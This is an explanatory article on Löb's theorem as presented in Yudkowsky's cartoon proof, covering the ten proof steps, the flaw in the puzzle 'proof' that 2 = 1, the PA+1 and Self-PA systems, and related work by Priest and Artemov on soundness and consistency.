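# Yudkowsky's Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem: the proof, the puzzle and the limits of self-trust

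## What does Löb's theorem say, and how does the cartoon prove it?

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. The German mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can seldom prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. It can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C" only for statements C that it can already prove.

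Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 17 August 2008, and the post is now on the forum LessWrong. He and Marcello Herreshoff drew the proof as a cartoon because they wanted to see at a glance why the theorem is true. The main character is a smiling face named PA, short for Peano Arithmetic, the standard formal system for the natural numbers. The cartoon's ten-step proof is valid. After it, Yudkowsky presents a separate argument that seems to use the theorem to prove that 2 = 1, and asks readers to find the flaw in that argument.

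### Arithmetic that talks about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference.

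PA's statements are only about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how they can express claims about proofs. He assigned a number to every statement and every proof. Graham Priest's *Inference* (2021) compares this to the way a computer's memory holds a program as one long binary number. With this numbering, checking whether proof number n establishes statement number m is a calculation, and PA has a formula for every calculation of this sort, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains. "C is provable" therefore becomes the arithmetical claim that some number n passes this check when m is the number of C.

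Logicians abbreviate that claim as □C. It is a sentence inside PA, and PA may or may not prove it. PA ⊢ C, by contrast, is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that PA has a proof of C. The cartoon makes the two easy to confuse. One reader commented on the post that "PA says X" in the drawings means PA ⊢ X, while "PA says (PA says X)" means PA ⊢ □X, so two different notions look like one notion applied twice.

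A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If PA is consistent, then by a theorem of Gödel's it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". But the enlarged system is not sound, because it proves that axiom.

In logic, A → B means "if A then B". It is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, whether or not A has anything to do with B. The rule called modus ponens lets us infer B from A and A → B.

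### The theorem

Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form □C → C, "if PA has a proof of C, then C". There is one such statement for each sentence C, and the whole collection is the soundness schema, because together its members express that PA proves nothing false. The theorem is:

If PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.

The converse is trivial, since a system that proves C also proves "if X, then C" for any X. So PA proves an instance of the schema exactly when it proves that instance's C.

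This is surprising because the schema looks harmless, since every instance of it is true if PA is sound. In *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky introduces the result by asking where trust in PA comes from. People have watched PA for a long time without finding an error, so they generalise, as scientists do. A proof within PA that PA is sound would be better. Gödel had ruled out a proof that covers all statements, but a proof for some modest class of statements, such as simple sums, might still be possible.

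The cartoon uses "1 + 2 = 5" as its example. We would like PA to prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". Since 1 + 2 is not 5, this amounts to proving that PA contains no proof of 1 + 2 = 5. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this implication, it would also prove 1 + 2 = 5 and would therefore be inconsistent.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a mathematician proved in PA that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove the conjecture itself, even though the first result seems weaker. A commenter under the post compared PA to a fortune-teller who will promise "if I tell you the sky is clear, it is clear" only on days when the sky is clear.

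Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952, which was whether a system proves a formula that expresses its own provability or leaves it undecided. Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence* that Georg Kreisel first replied that the answer depends on which formula is used to express "provable", and that Henkin rejected Kreisel's formulas as contrived. Löb showed in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that the sentence is provable for every reasonable choice of that formula. If H is equivalent in PA to □H, then PA proves □H → H, so by the theorem PA proves H. Löb's first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general form.

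### A sentence about its own proof

The proof depends on the Löb sentence, L, which means "if PA proves this very sentence, then C", where C is the statement we are applying the theorem to. PA has no word for "this sentence", so L has to refer to itself indirectly.

Yudkowsky gives the detour as a recipe for substitution. In slightly plainer words than the cartoon's, begin with an incomplete sentence and name it T:

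"If filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation gives a provable sentence, then C."

Filling T's blank with a quotation of T gives a complete sentence, which begins "If filling the blank in T with its own quotation gives a provable sentence". Following the instruction in that opening produces the same sentence again, so the sentence refers to itself.

In arithmetic, numbers do the work of quotations. Löb defined a function B(k, n): take the formula whose number is k, replace its variable a by the number n, and give the number of the result. The formula "if B(a, a) is the number of a provable formula, then C" has a number of its own, say k. Put k in place of a, and the new formula is about the formula numbered B(k, k), which by the definition of B is the new formula itself. Hence

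PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C),

where ↔ means "if and only if". Anyone can construct L for any C they like, including a false one. Constructing it does not prove it.

Sentences like this are known for producing paradoxes, as the cartoon shows with its "Santa Claus" sentence: "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then, as it states, Santa Claus exists if the sentence is true. We assumed that it is true, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The American logician Haskell Curry published a paradox of this type in 1942. At the referee's suggestion, Löb closed his paper with a version of it, derived by the same method as the theorem, and with the remark that it never uses the word "not".

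L has the same form as the Santa Claus sentence, with "provable" in place of "true", but it doesn't cause the same paradox, for two reasons. First, PA can express "provable" but has no formula for "true", so nobody can write the Santa Claus sentence in arithmetic. Second, and more important for the proof, Curry's argument relies on going from "S is true" to S, and PA has no equivalent step for provability. The same reasoning applied to L stops at "if L is provable, then C is provable", because PA can't prove in general that □C implies C. Löb's theorem assumes that PA can prove this for one particular C, which lets the argument continue to a proof of C.

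Priest thinks this account is too quick. On the usual view, the paradox shows that some instances of "S is true if and only if S" fail. Yet every instance of □C → C is true, and PA merely lacks proofs of most of them. An axiom system is supposed to capture truths, so Priest looks to arithmetics built on a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Some of these prove the whole soundness schema. They are also inconsistent, and Löb's proof fails in them because they give up modus ponens. These are serious drawbacks, and Löb's theorem still holds for PA, which uses ordinary logic.

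### The ten steps

Besides ordinary logic, the proof needs three facts about □.

- **Necessitation:** if PA ⊢ X, then PA ⊢ □X. A proof of X has a number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number passes the check.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA ⊢ □X → □□X. This is necessitation carried out inside PA. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the full demonstration takes about a dozen tedious pages.
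- **Distribution:** PA ⊢ □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Given a proof of X → Y and a proof of X, write one after the other, add Y as a last line, and the result is a proof of Y.

The cartoon labels these A1, A2 and A3. Necessitation is a rule about what PA has proved, whereas the other two are statements that PA proves. We can't use it to infer □X from X when X is only an assumption, since an assumption can be true and still have no proof in PA.

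Larry D'Anna, a reader, wrote the cartoon's pictures out as formulas in a comment under the post. Every formula in the table has an unwritten "PA ⊢" in front of it, meaning that PA proves the formula, given that PA proves line 2.

| Step | Formula | Justification | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | construction of L | L is provable exactly when "if L is provable, then C" is provable. |
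| 2 | □C → C | Löb's hypothesis | If C is provable, then C. |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | distribution | If "if L is provable, then C" is provable, and "L is provable" is provable, then C is provable. |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | 1 and 3 | If L is provable, and "L is provable" is provable, then C is provable. |
| 5 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation | If L is provable, then "L is provable" is provable. |
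| 6 | □L → □C | 4 and 5 | If L is provable, then C is provable. |
| 7 | □L → C | 6 and 2 | If L is provable, then C. |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | necessitation, from 7 | "If L is provable, then C" is provable. |
| 9 | □L | 8 and 1 | L is provable. |
| 10 | C | 9 and 7 | C. |

Step 1 needs slightly more than the definition of L. PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → C. By necessitation, PA also proves that this equivalence is provable. By distribution, it then proves that if either side is provable, so is the other.

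Steps 3 to 6 carry out the Santa Claus reasoning in arithmetic. They don't use the hypothesis, so "if L is provable, then C is provable" holds for every C, true or false. The hypothesis is used only in step 7, to get from □L → □C to □L → C, which is exactly what L states. PA has now proved this statement, so step 8 records that it is provable. Step 1 then gives the provability of L, and step 7 gives C.

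The ten steps are the same when C is "1 + 2 = 5". The last line is then a false sum because the hypothesis cannot hold if PA is consistent.

The inference in step 9 is sound, but the cartoon cites only step 1 and modus ponens for it. Readers noticed that step 8 is also needed, because step 1 is a biconditional and modus ponens can't be applied to it alone.

### Attempts at a clearer proof, and the machine-checked versions

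Fourteen years later, the mathematician Andrew Critch called the cartoon the best attempt he had seen at making the theorem intuitive, but "still quite confusing". In *Open technical problem* (2022), he attributed the confusion to L. He argued that people rarely encounter sentences that refer to themselves, but often read documents that do, and don't find it strange when a text mentions its own aims. So he asked for a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole and doesn't use L. He called such a proof "Quinean", after the quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. He guessed that he would need about three months to work it out.

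A reply to Critch doubted that there was anything to gain. It compared Löb's theorem to the Y combinator, a device from the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for defining functions. Given a function f, the Y combinator produces something that f leaves unchanged by applying a piece of code to itself. This makes recursion possible in a language with no built-in self-reference. Löb's proof does the same with one extra layer of quotation, because a proof can handle only the number of a statement, while a program can handle the thing itself. On this view, a proof that opens by citing its own number already assumes what Löb's theorem provides, which only hides the work.

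Critch granted that a Quinean proof would need much of the same machinery as the usual one and would be longer. He still thought it worth having for readers, such as lawyers, who are used to documents that refer to themselves. He and the objector were partly answering different questions. The objection is strong on which proof is logically simpler, but not on which is easier to understand, which was Critch's concern.

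His follow-up post, *Löb’s Lemma*, is more modest and keeps L. It isolates the part of the proof that doesn't use the hypothesis and strengthens it to an equivalence: PA proves that L is provable if and only if C is. Intuitively, L has no content beyond the C at its end. Given the lemma, proving the theorem takes six lines.

Proof assistants, programs that check every inference mechanically, have verified the proof. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, gave a proof in the assistant Isabelle, using a theory of finite sets in place of PA. It builds on Lawrence Paulson's earlier formalisation of Gödel's theorems, so it needs only about a hundred lines.

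Arithmetic was harder. In *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) hoped to avoid the tedious construction of □ by assuming a version of Church's thesis, roughly that PA can represent every function definable in the proof assistant Rocq. This failed because the assumption lets PA prove facts about each particular number but does not yield the corresponding statements about all numbers, which internal necessitation needs. Their proof for arithmetic therefore assumes the three facts about □.

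Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, closed that gap in the proof assistant Lean. They built the provability formula explicitly and derived all three facts for it in a fragment of PA with restricted induction, so the result also covers PA. They also checked the version of the theorem stated inside the system, □(□C → C) → □C, where both the hypothesis and the conclusion carry a box.

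## Where does the argument that 2 = 1 go wrong?

The puzzle that follows the cartoon in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* combines Löb's theorem with a standard result called the deduction theorem. By the deduction theorem, if PA with H as an extra axiom proves F (PA + H ⊢ F), then PA alone proves H → F (PA ⊢ H → F). This justifies the everyday practice of proving "if H, then F" by assuming H and deriving F.

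Yudkowsky's argument runs as follows.

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
2. So by the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C, for every C.
3. In general, (X → Y) → Y implies (not X) → Y.
4. So (not □C) → C. Every statement that lacks a proof is true.
5. I cannot prove that 2 = 1.
6. Therefore 2 = 1.

Line 3 is valid, although it drew the first complaint in the comments. A reader substituted smoke for X and fire for Y, and asked how the absence of smoke could mean fire. Suppose that (X → Y) → Y is true and X is false. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so X → Y is true, and Y follows. (X → Y) → Y is false only when X and Y are both false, so it is equivalent to "X or Y". The example sounds absurd because its premise is so strong. The premise is "if smoke implies fire, then there is fire", not just "smoke implies fire". It is equivalent to "there is smoke or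 there is fire", so if there is no smoke, there must be fire.

Another reader objected to any conditional whose "if" part is false, arguing that a PA that proved 6 to be prime would no longer be PA. D'Anna replied that mathematicians do use "if" this way. Because PA uses the same conditional, it would prove line 4 if it proved line 2, so the mistake is in line 2.

### Two meanings of "have"

"Whenever we have □C → C" can mean that PA has proved □C → C, or that we have assumed it. By Löb's theorem, if PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C. But the deduction theorem needs a derivation of C from the assumption, which is PA + (□C → C) ⊢ C. Löb's theorem does not cover what PA proves with an extra axiom, so it does not supply that derivation, and the deduction theorem cannot be applied. D'Anna gave this diagnosis early in the thread.

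Mathematical prose makes this mistake easy to make. The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, labels the line corresponding to □C → C in its proof "by assumption of the theorem". The theorem assumes that the system proves this line.

"If PA proves A, then PA proves B" is much weaker than "PA proves A → B". The first holds whenever PA doesn't prove A, whatever B is. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, give a minimal example. Let P and Q be two unrelated statements. Pure logic proves neither, so if logic proves P, then logic proves Q. Yet logic does not prove P → Q. The example comes from J. Jay Zeman's 1973 criticism of a fellow logician, Robert Feys. Zeman read Feys as understanding the deduction theorem in just this way, so someone may already have made the puzzle's mistake sincerely in print.

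### The step that fails

Yudkowsky wanted a different answer. He hinted that pinpointing the flaw requires naming one of the ten steps in the cartoon's proof, and that any other analysis was "inexact at best, and more probably mistaken". When D'Anna protested that his own answer was complete, Yudkowsky asked him to read every "PA says" in the cartoon as "PA + (□C → C) says". Step 2 is □C → C itself, so it now holds trivially. If the other nine steps also held, step 10 would give PA + (□C → C) ⊢ C, and the deduction theorem would then give the puzzle's formula. The task is therefore to find which step fails.

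Steps 1, 3 and 5 are theorems of PA, so they remain available when we add an axiom. Steps 4, 6 and 7 follow by ordinary logic. Step 7 is □L → C, "if the Löb sentence is provable, then C", and it depends on the assumption because it uses step 2. Step 8 then puts a box in front of step 7 by necessitation. This is unjustified because the box still means "provable in PA" and necessitation applies only to what PA proves, whereas we know only that PA *with the assumption* proves □L → C.

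In *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, IssaRice tried to extend the rule to the enlarged system, so that if PA + (□C → C) proves X, then it also proves □X. This doesn't follow from the original rule, because the enlarged system may prove an X that PA does not.

The usual proof of the deduction theorem shows why the theorem doesn't cover derivations with such a step. The proof takes a derivation of F from H and puts "H →" in front of every line. The axioms are still provable in this form, since a true statement follows from anything, and H itself becomes H → H. Where the derivation used modus ponens to get B from A and A → B, we can get H → B from H → A and H → (A → B). But if a line □A came from A by necessitation, we would have to get H → □A from H → A, and no rule allows that. Such a rule would make A → □A a theorem for every A, since we could take H to be A, and every true statement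 would then have a proof.

The error is easiest to see when C is "2 = 1". The Löb sentence then means "if PA proves this sentence, then 2 = 1", which amounts to "PA does not prove this sentence". That is the sentence G from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Step 7 becomes "PA does not prove G", which is true if PA is consistent. Step 8 becomes "PA proves that PA does not prove G". If step 8 were true, PA would also prove G, because G is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". By necessitation, PA would then prove that G is provable, and so contradict itself. So if PA is consistent, step 8 is false even though step 7 is true.

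A reader named Douglas Knight had answered "8". Yudkowsky deleted the answer from Knight's comment and congratulated him. D'Anna first suspected step 7, where the hypothesis comes in. He then went through the steps one by one and objected to step 8, writing in capital letters that no rule of first-order logic allowed it. Yudkowsky told him that "8" would have been enough.

Some readers thought the demand for a number was unreasonable. One argued that a proof exists to give us a black box, so once we have a theorem, we should be able to use it and explain its misuse without looking inside the proof. Brian Jaress agreed that the flaw lay in the misuse of the two theorems, and that it was odd to locate it in a valid proof. D'Anna concluded that "both of these views are correct".

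The objectors are right that the mismatch between the two theorems is enough to reject the argument, but it doesn't settle whether PA + (□C → C) proves C anyway. If every step in the cartoon were an ordinary inference from the hypothesis, PA + (□C → C) would prove C, and line 2 would be true despite the loose wording. Step 8 is the reason the cartoon's proof doesn't establish this. Jaress repeated the original mistake when trying to restate the argument correctly, citing the deduction theorem to go from "if PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C" to "PA ⊢ (□C → C) → C", and D'Anna had to point it out again.

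### Could another proof establish the formula?

A failed step shows only that one derivation fails. To show that no derivation works for every C, we need a C for which PA does not prove (□C → C) → C, such as "2 = 1". PA proves that 2 is not 1, so within PA the assumption □C → C is equivalent to "PA does not prove 2 = 1", which is the claim that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, that claim is true, and so is every axiom of PA + (□C → C), so the enlarged system can't prove 2 = 1.

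We can also see this from the formula. Since (X → Y) → Y is equivalent to "X or Y", line 2 of the puzzle means "C is provable or C is true". If C is "2 = 1", then C is false, so the line amounts to "PA is inconsistent", which a sound system does not prove. Consistency alone is not enough for this argument, because a consistent system can still prove this falsehood. One reader believed that (not □C) → C was a theorem of PA. A reply explained that this would not strictly contradict PA's consistency, but it would mean that PA proves its own inconsistency.

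The formula does hold for some statements. It holds trivially for any C that PA proves, and it also holds for Gödel's sentence G, which PA does not prove if PA is consistent. By construction, PA ⊢ G ↔ not □G, and one direction of this is (not □G) → G, which is line 4 for G. The assumption □G → G therefore yields G. Suppose G were provable. Then by the assumption G would be true, which means that G is not provable. So G is not provable, and therefore G. This derivation never puts a box around a line that rests on the assumption, so the deduction theorem applies to it. The argument that 2 = 1 goes wrong by assuming that the formula holds for every C.

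### The same confusion in modal logic, and what does follow

Modal logic, the study of notions such as necessity and knowledge, also uses a box and a rule of necessitation. Several textbooks state that the deduction theorem fails there. As Hakli and Negri report, they argue that necessitation takes us from an assumption A to □A, although A → □A is not a theorem. In Melvin Fitting's example, we assume that it is raining, apply necessitation, and discharge the assumption. We have then proved that if it is raining, it is necessarily raining.

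Hakli and Negri reply that the argument goes wrong by treating an assumption as an axiom. They restrict necessitation to lines that depend on no assumptions, and prove the deduction theorem in its usual form. If the last line of a derivation is □B, obtained by necessitation, then B was a theorem. So □B is a theorem too, and A → □B follows for any A. They compare the restriction to the one on "for all". We can extend a result proved for an arbitrary number x to every number, but we can't conclude that every number is even from the assumption that x is even.

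Logicians already had terms for this. *Does FS Violate the Deduction Theorem?* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, credits T. J. Smiley with distinguishing in 1963 between rules of inference, which apply to assumptions, and rules of proof, which apply only to theorems. Modus ponens is a rule of inference and necessitation is a rule of proof. The misunderstanding persists. Wen (2020), in *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, lists it among four common errors and counts six definitions of "derivable from premises" in the literature. Three of the six are equivalent, and under those three the deduction theorem holds without special conditions.

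Some logicians keep necessitation unrestricted and change the deduction theorem instead. In the version that Hakli and Negri quote from Chagrov and Zakharyaschev, boxing lines that depend on A adds boxed copies of A to the "if" part of the conclusion. The cartoon boxes such a line once, at step 8. The corresponding result for PA is

PA ⊢ ((□C → C) and □(□C → C)) → C.

The puzzle leaves out the requirement that □C → C be provable in PA, as well as true, before we can conclude C. When C is "2 = 1", PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

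We can get the missing condition from the ten steps themselves. Steps 1 to 7 never box a line that rests on the assumption, so the deduction theorem applies to them:

PA ⊢ (□C → C) → (□L → C).

This conditional is a theorem, so necessitation applies to the whole of it. Distribution, which carries a box across an arrow, then gives

PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □(□L → C).

By step 1, □(□L → C) implies □L, and by step 6, □L implies □C. Hence

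PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

This is the internal form of Löb's theorem, and D'Anna wrote in the thread that the puzzle should have used it. The puzzle's argument goes wrong by boxing the consequence while the assumption is still open. If we discharge the assumption first and then box the result, the assumption gets a box as well.

### Other answers from the comments

Many readers blamed the last two lines of the puzzle. Some pointed out that PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that 2 = 1 has no proof. Others observed that a person's failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Both remarks are true, but line 4 is false whether or not the last premise is provable. If (not □C) → C held for "2 = 1", then either PA would prove 2 = 1 or 2 would equal 1. D'Anna told one reader that 2 = 1 would follow either way, since we trust what PA proves.

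Several people noticed that Löb's theorem concludes that C is *provable*, and proposed (□C → C) → □C as the correct formula. This is worse than the original, because (X → Y) → X is equivalent to X, so the proposal means that every C is provable. One commenter who proposed it worked out that it is true only when C is provable, and concluded that 2 = 1 posed no problem, but this makes the formula false for 2 = 1. The correct formula, □(□C → C) → □C, also has a box around the assumption.

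One reader removed the outer box from both sides of the internal form and got the puzzle's formula. After hours of thought, he couldn't see what was wrong with that. But □A → □B means that if A has a proof, so does B, and this can hold even when A is true and B is false. For example, internal necessitation says that PA proves □X → □□X for every X. Removing the outer boxes gives X → □X, which is false when X is Gödel's sentence G, since G is true and has no proof. A reply linked this mistake to step 8 of the proof. Removing the boxes from the whole proof would require X → □X at that step, which PA does not prove.

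One commenter offered a subtler defence of line 4, arguing that it is unsurprising. If PA proved that some C is unprovable, it would prove its own consistency, and would therefore be inconsistent and prove C as well. This argument correctly shows that if PA proves "not □C", then PA proves C. But the commenter concluded that PA proves (not □C) → C, which repeats the puzzle's error with a different statement in the "if" part.

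### Changing what the box means

If step 8 fails because the box refers to PA while the derivation takes place in a larger system, we might let the box refer to the larger system instead. Sebastian Hagen asked in the thread whether Yudkowsky's question required this, and IssaRice lists the same question as unanswered.

One possible repair is to build a new Löb sentence with ■ in place of □, where ■X means "PA + (□C → C) has a proof of X". Necessitation now works, because the enlarged system can verify its own proofs just as PA can, and step 8 goes through. But step 7 now needs ■C → C, and the assumption is still □C → C. That assumption covers only proofs of C in PA, and the enlarged system may have others, so the gap is now at step 7.

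To close this gap, the assumption would have to cover proofs in the system we get by adding that same assumption to PA. Gödel's method of self-reference provides such a sentence. Let H mean "if PA + H proves C, then C", and let ■ now stand for provability in PA + H, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ (■C → C). All ten steps then work in PA + H and give PA + H ⊢ C. The deduction theorem applies properly here, so PA ⊢ H → C.

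Yet C also implies H, because H is equivalent to a conditional that ends in C. So PA proves that H and C are equivalent, which makes H → C as trivial as C → C. When C is "2 = 1", assuming H is the same as assuming that 2 = 1.

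## Why can a formal system not vouch for itself, and what did Yudkowsky take from that about morality?

Mathematicians who trust PA can conclude that C is true once they show that PA has a proof of C, even if they don't write the proof out. This step from □C to C is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □C → C only when it also proves C, and in that case the step isn't needed to prove C.

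For any given number n, PA proves "if n is the number of a proof of C, then C". If n is the number of such a proof, PA proves C, and if it isn't, PA can verify that the "if" part is false. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, calls this principle explicit reflection, and his *Provability of Consistency* (2026) traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938. PA can't in general prove "if *some* number is the number of a proof of C, then C", which covers all numbers at once.

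### Gödel's second theorem in two lines

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. To derive it from Löb's theorem, let C be "2 = 1", and suppose that PA proves "not □(2 = 1)", the claim that it is consistent. Then

PA ⊢ □(2 = 1) → 2 = 1, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true;

PA ⊢ 2 = 1, by Löb's theorem.

So if PA proves that it is consistent, it is inconsistent.

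We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, given that Gödel's theorem holds for PA with any extra axiom. Suppose PA proves □C → C, and we add the axiom "not C". The enlarged system proves "not □C", meaning that PA has no proof of C. It can also prove that if PA has no proof of C, adding "not C" to PA cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves C. This argument may be easier to follow than the cartoon's, although it leaves the self-reference to the proof of Gödel's theorem.

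The post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* had "consistency" in place of "soundness" until a reader corrected it. Soundness here is the schema "if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves C, then C". Gödel's theorem concerns only the case where C is a contradiction, while Löb's covers every C that PA does not prove.

### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

Yudkowsky turned to self-trust in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, published on 19 August 2008, two days after the cartoon. Nobody has found PA proving a falsehood, so every statement □C → C seems to be true. Adding these statements to PA as axioms should therefore be safe, yet Löb's theorem seems to show that the extended system proves everything.

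PA+1 is Yudkowsky's name for PA with every □C → C added as an axiom, where □ still means "provable in PA". If PA is sound, these axioms are true, so PA+1 is sound too. It is also stronger than PA, because it proves that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem holds for PA+1 as well, but there it is about proofs in PA+1, and the new axioms cover only proofs in PA. We could add more axioms to do the same for PA+1, and keep going. Each system in the series would vouch for the ones below it, but not for itself.

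Self-PA is PA plus the axiom ■C → C for every statement C, where ■ means "provable in Self-PA". It meets the condition of Löb's theorem for every C, so it proves every C, including 2 = 1.

Yudkowsky compares the three systems to calculators. PA is like an ordinary calculator, which works out 2 + 3 when someone presses "2 + 3" and displays 5. PA+1 is like a calculator that simulates the ordinary one, perhaps transistor by transistor, and also displays 5. Self-PA is like a circular calculator, which works out what it will itself display when someone presses "2 + 3", so whatever it displays is correct, even 54.

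The circular calculator is only loosely comparable to Self-PA, since it displays one arbitrary answer while Self-PA proves all of them. A system that vouches for itself about a single statement is a closer match. The sentence H from the last section, "if PA + H proves C, then C", is equivalent to C, so a system that vouches for itself only about Goldbach's conjecture has assumed the conjecture. Another system could assume its negation in the same way.

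### Writing a system into its own axioms

An axiom that mentions the system it belongs to looks circular, and one commenter asked how anyone could construct Self-PA rigorously. Another answered with a simpler system that asserts only its own consistency. Begin with a formula S(x), which means "x is the number of a sentence, and PA with that sentence as an extra axiom is consistent". Gödel's method of self-reference then gives a sentence Φ such that

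PA ⊢ Φ ↔ (PA + Φ is consistent).

PA + Φ has Φ as an axiom, so it proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent. Φ is a false sentence that PA can refute, so this is not a paradox. Φ is in effect the sentence H with "2 = 1" as C.

Asserting soundness takes infinitely many axioms, one for each statement C, so we need a program to list them. The program can refer to its own code, as a quine does, and list every axiom of the form "if C follows from the axioms that this program lists, then C".

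### Failing to prove soundness and asserting it

According to the summary attached to *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". In March 2023 a reader of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected blog posts, objected in *Why do the Sequences say that “Löb’s Theorem shows…”?* that the theorem does not show this. As the reader understood them, the theorems of Gödel and Löb show that a system fails to prove certain things about itself. The summary adds that the system would become inconsistent if it asserted them, which is much worse than failing to prove them.

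The reply was that this follows directly from Löb's theorem. If a system disproves a statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, but proves the schema's instance for it, then the system also proves the statement and so contradicts itself.

PA does not prove its own soundness schema, which is harmless. But a system that has its own soundness schema among its axioms proves every instance of it. The condition of Löb's theorem then holds for every C, so the system proves every C and is inconsistent. The summary is therefore right if "its own soundness" means the soundness of the whole system, including the new axioms. If we add to PA only the claim that PA is sound, we get PA+1, which avoids this problem.

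The questioner stated the theorem correctly, but then argued informally for a longer version, □(□P → P) → □P → P, with an extra "→ P" at the end. That extra step infers P from "P is provable", which is the self-trust in dispute.

The schema □C → C doesn't need the word "true", and its two sides can differ. If PA is sound, Gödel's sentence G holds and □G does not. This counts against another commenter's argument that the word "soundness" means nothing inside a formal system because the system has no notion of truth apart from provability.

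### Priest: change the logic

Graham Priest wants an arithmetic that proves its whole soundness schema. In his essay in *Inference*, he argues that to prove something is to establish it, so □C → C seems true by the meaning of "prove". Some step in Löb's proof must then fail, or the system would prove everything, and Priest considers two candidates. One is contraction, the rule that takes A → (A → B) to A → B, which step 6 of the cartoon's proof relies on. He finds contraction the more dubious of the two, but suspects that much of ordinary number theory would be unprovable without it.

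The other candidate is modus ponens. In standard mathematics, A → B means "not A, or B". In a paraconsistent logic, A can be both true and false. Then "not A, or B" is true whatever B is, so we can't infer B from A and A → B.

The paraconsistent arithmetics that Priest favours prove every arithmetical truth, but they also prove both G and its negation. Provable statements are true in them, but some are also false, so a proof of C no longer rules out "not C". Their guarantee of soundness therefore doesn't rule out errors, which is what people usually want such a guarantee for.

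### Artemov: change the statement of consistency

A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how it fits with Artemov's *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), which offers a proof of PA's consistency that PA can formalise. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the usual formula, Con(PA), expresses consistency correctly. Con(PA) means "for every x, x is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". PA's axioms hold for the natural numbers, but also for nonstandard models, which contain extra, infinite elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, an infinite element satisfies the formula for being the number of a proof of 0 = 1, although no real proof corresponds to it. PA proves only what holds in all its models, so it cannot prove Con(PA).

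Artemov therefore expresses consistency as an infinite series of statements: "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. He describes one procedure, the selector s, which turns any number n into a PA proof of the statement about n. Given a derivation, the selector first measures how complex its formulas are. PA has no definition of truth for all formulas, but it has one for formulas up to any fixed complexity. Using the appropriate definition, the selector shows that the axioms in the derivation are true, that every rule preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. So the derivation doesn't contain 0 = 1. PA proves that the selector always succeeds:

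PA ⊢ for every x, s(x) is a proof of "x is not a proof of 0 = 1".

Deriving Con(PA) from this would require going from "s(x) proves this" to "this is so" for all x at once, but explicit reflection allows that step only for one given number at a time. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends Artemov's construction to set theory and notes that it provides no general way to get from provability to truth. The soundness schema is still unprovable.

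Logicians disagree about the value of the result. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, Chow (2019) thought that this kind of thing had been known for a long time. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), posted to the same list, argued that the notion of consistency involved is very weak. Artemov (2019) replied under the same title that the critic had analysed a formula that Artemov himself had rejected.

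Artemov himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that a much simpler selector also works. It checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If x is not, it writes out the check as a proof of that. If x is, it derives the required statement from 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, but it would succeed even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov calls its output in that case a "fake proof", and counts a selector as a consistency proof only if it comes from a genuine argument that no derivation ends in contradiction. This requires an informal judgement, but he points out that logicians already make one when they prefer Con(PA) to contrived consistency formulas that PA can prove.

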